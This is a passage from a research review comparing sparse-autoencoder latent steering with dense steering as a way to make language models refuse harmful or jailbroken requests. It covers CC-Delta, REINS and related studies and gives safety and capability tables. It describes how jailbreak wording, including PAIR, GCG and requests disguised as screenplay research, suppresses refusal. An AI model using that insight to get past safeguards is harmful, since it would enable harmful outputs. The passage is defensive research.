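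Combining latents is another way to get closer to r. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, by neverix and colleagues, does this with two latents for Phi-3 Mini. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a pair, 22373 and 20528, but clamped both to 12. The model then refused 98.8% of harmful WildGuard prompts and 90.3% of harmless ones. Its MMLU score fell to 26.0%, about the level of guessing, and its GSM8K score fell to 8.3%.

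This result is weak evidence against combining latents, because adding a second latent at full strength also makes the total push longer. If the two directions are perpendicular, its length is about 17 instead of 12. A fairer test would divide a push of fixed length between the latents. The GCG experiment used the same pair at much lower clamp values and the side effects were small, but the paper gives no WildGuard results at those values.

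### Latents chosen from matched prompts

More recent methods choose latents differently. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* introduces CC-Delta, which compares the same harmful request with and without jailbreak wording around it. It works as follows:

1. Find the words of the original request inside the jailbreak prompt, and average each latent's activation over those tokens only.
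2. Subtract this average from the latent's average on the plain request.
3. Keep the latents whose difference is consistently positive or consistently negative across 2,020 pairs of prompts, and rank them by the size and consistency of the difference.
4. While the model runs, add the average difference to the top n latents, multiplied by a chosen strength.

The method usually needs tens to hundreds of latents to restore what the jailbreak wording removed. The researchers suggest that earlier attempts failed partly because they used only a few.

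They compared CC-Delta on four chat models with a dense method applied at the same layer, which adds the average difference between activations without using a dictionary. The safety score is 100 minus a rating of how successful the jailbreaks were. The table gives the best safety score at which no measure of general ability fell by more than ten points.

| Model | Dictionary's training data | No steering | Dense method | CC-Delta |
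|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | General text | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General text in chat format | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General text | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web text, chat logs and some misaligned examples | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 |

CC-Delta mostly preserved general knowledge, with MMLU falling by less than three points on every model. Its main side effect was worse instruction following, with scores falling by about seven to nine points. Stronger settings raised safety scores to about 99, but fluency collapsed, and the models' answers were often safe because they made no sense.

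The gains were larger against PAIR, which CC-Delta's training pairs did not include. When the researchers allowed a loss of up to 25 points on each ability measure, the safety score on Llama rose from 17 to 67 with CC-Delta but only to 18 with the dense method.

The researchers did not vary the training data for any of these public dictionaries. The table's largest advantage over the dense method was on Qwen2.5, whose dictionary was trained partly on chat logs, but the models and dictionary types also differ. The next largest was on Llama, whose dictionary was trained only on general text. As in *Qwen-Scope*, the researchers used jailbreak prompts to help choose latents that a dictionary had learned without them.

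The researchers also compared 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries with different levels of sparsity. Neither L0 nor explained variance reliably predicted how well a dictionary worked for steering. So the better reconstruction that Li and colleagues got from safety text on Llama 3.1 8B doesn't imply that their dictionary would steer better.

The chosen latents are hard to interpret. Published descriptions of the top ones for Llama mention music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java code. Nearly all the highest-ranked latents have about the same average activation on the plain requests, and most never fire once the jailbreak wording is present. They may be responding to something simple that the plain requests have in common, such as their position in the prompt, rather than to separate kinds of harm. For a fixed setting, CC-Delta is equivalent to adding one constant vector, so the developer no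 longer needs the dictionary after computing that vector.

### Suppressing harm and adding refusal

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that strengthening refusal is not enough if the model still has strong support for a harmful answer. It therefore first runs the model without steering, finds the latents that contribute most to the opening of the answer, and sets them to zero in the steered run. It also strengthens a fixed set of refusal latents for the first eight tokens. In the larger of the two main models, it sets 12 latents to zero and strengthens 2.

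Ding and colleagues trained their own dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3.5 4B Base and 2B Base. They trained each on 300 million tokens from the Pile and 50 million from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, so safety text made up about 14% of the mixture. They did not vary this share or train a dictionary without the safety text.

The researchers wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as research for a screenplay, and kept a third for evaluation. A version called REINS-Gate applies the method only when a prompt's latents resemble those of harmful prompts.

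| Outcome, Qwen3.5 4B Base | No steering | REINS | REINS-Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Clear refusals | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Unusable output | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |

Most of the improvement came from real refusals rather than broken text. On the smaller model, harmful answers fell from 88.7% to 24.8%, but 12.8% of outputs were unusable. Without the gate, REINS changed the larger model's answers to 26% of the benchmark questions, so it too affects harmless inputs.

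In this experiment, the latents were more useful for detecting harmful requests than for steering the model to refuse them. The gate opened on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the harmless ones. Refusing whenever it opened would have left under 1% of the harmful requests to the unprotected model, whereas REINS-Gate still gave harmful answers to 26.7%. But the gate was trained on other prompts from the same collection, and it might do worse on requests disguised in a different way.

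Ding and colleagues report that REINS outperformed a baseline based on O'Brien and colleagues' work. However, the baseline suppressed latents linked to harmful prompts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal latent upwards. The comparison therefore doesn't show how clamping a refusal latent upwards would have performed.

### Comparing latents with dense steering on equal terms

Comparisons between steering methods depend on how strongly each one is applied, because a weak intervention can seem to preserve a model's abilities just by changing very little. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, propose comparing methods first at equal effect on behaviour and then at equal size of change to the activations. They add that the methods should act on the same layers, since a change spread over the whole model is not equivalent to the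 same total change at one layer. Under their protocol, a change in behaviour counts only if the output is coherent, and a second judge checks the results.

Luo and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and three sizes of Gemma 2, using the Llama Scope and Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained on general text. They did not vary that training data. They found that steering towards refusal with a dense refusal direction preserved the model's abilities better than steering with latents did.

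O'Brien and colleagues did not compare latent 22373 with r, so their experiment does not show whether r would have caused less damage in Phi-3 Mini. Luo and colleagues' result suggests it might have.

CC-Delta's results point the other way, but the two studies built their steering directions differently. Luo and colleagues ranked latents by their similarity to a refusal direction and used that direction as the dense alternative. CC-Delta selected latents by how jailbreak wording changes them, and its dense alternative used the average change over the whole prompt. When the researchers removed both token matching and statistical filtering from CC-Delta, it lost its advantage on Llama and reached high safety scores only with a large loss of general ability. On that model, how the latents were chosen mattered at least as much as having a dictionary.
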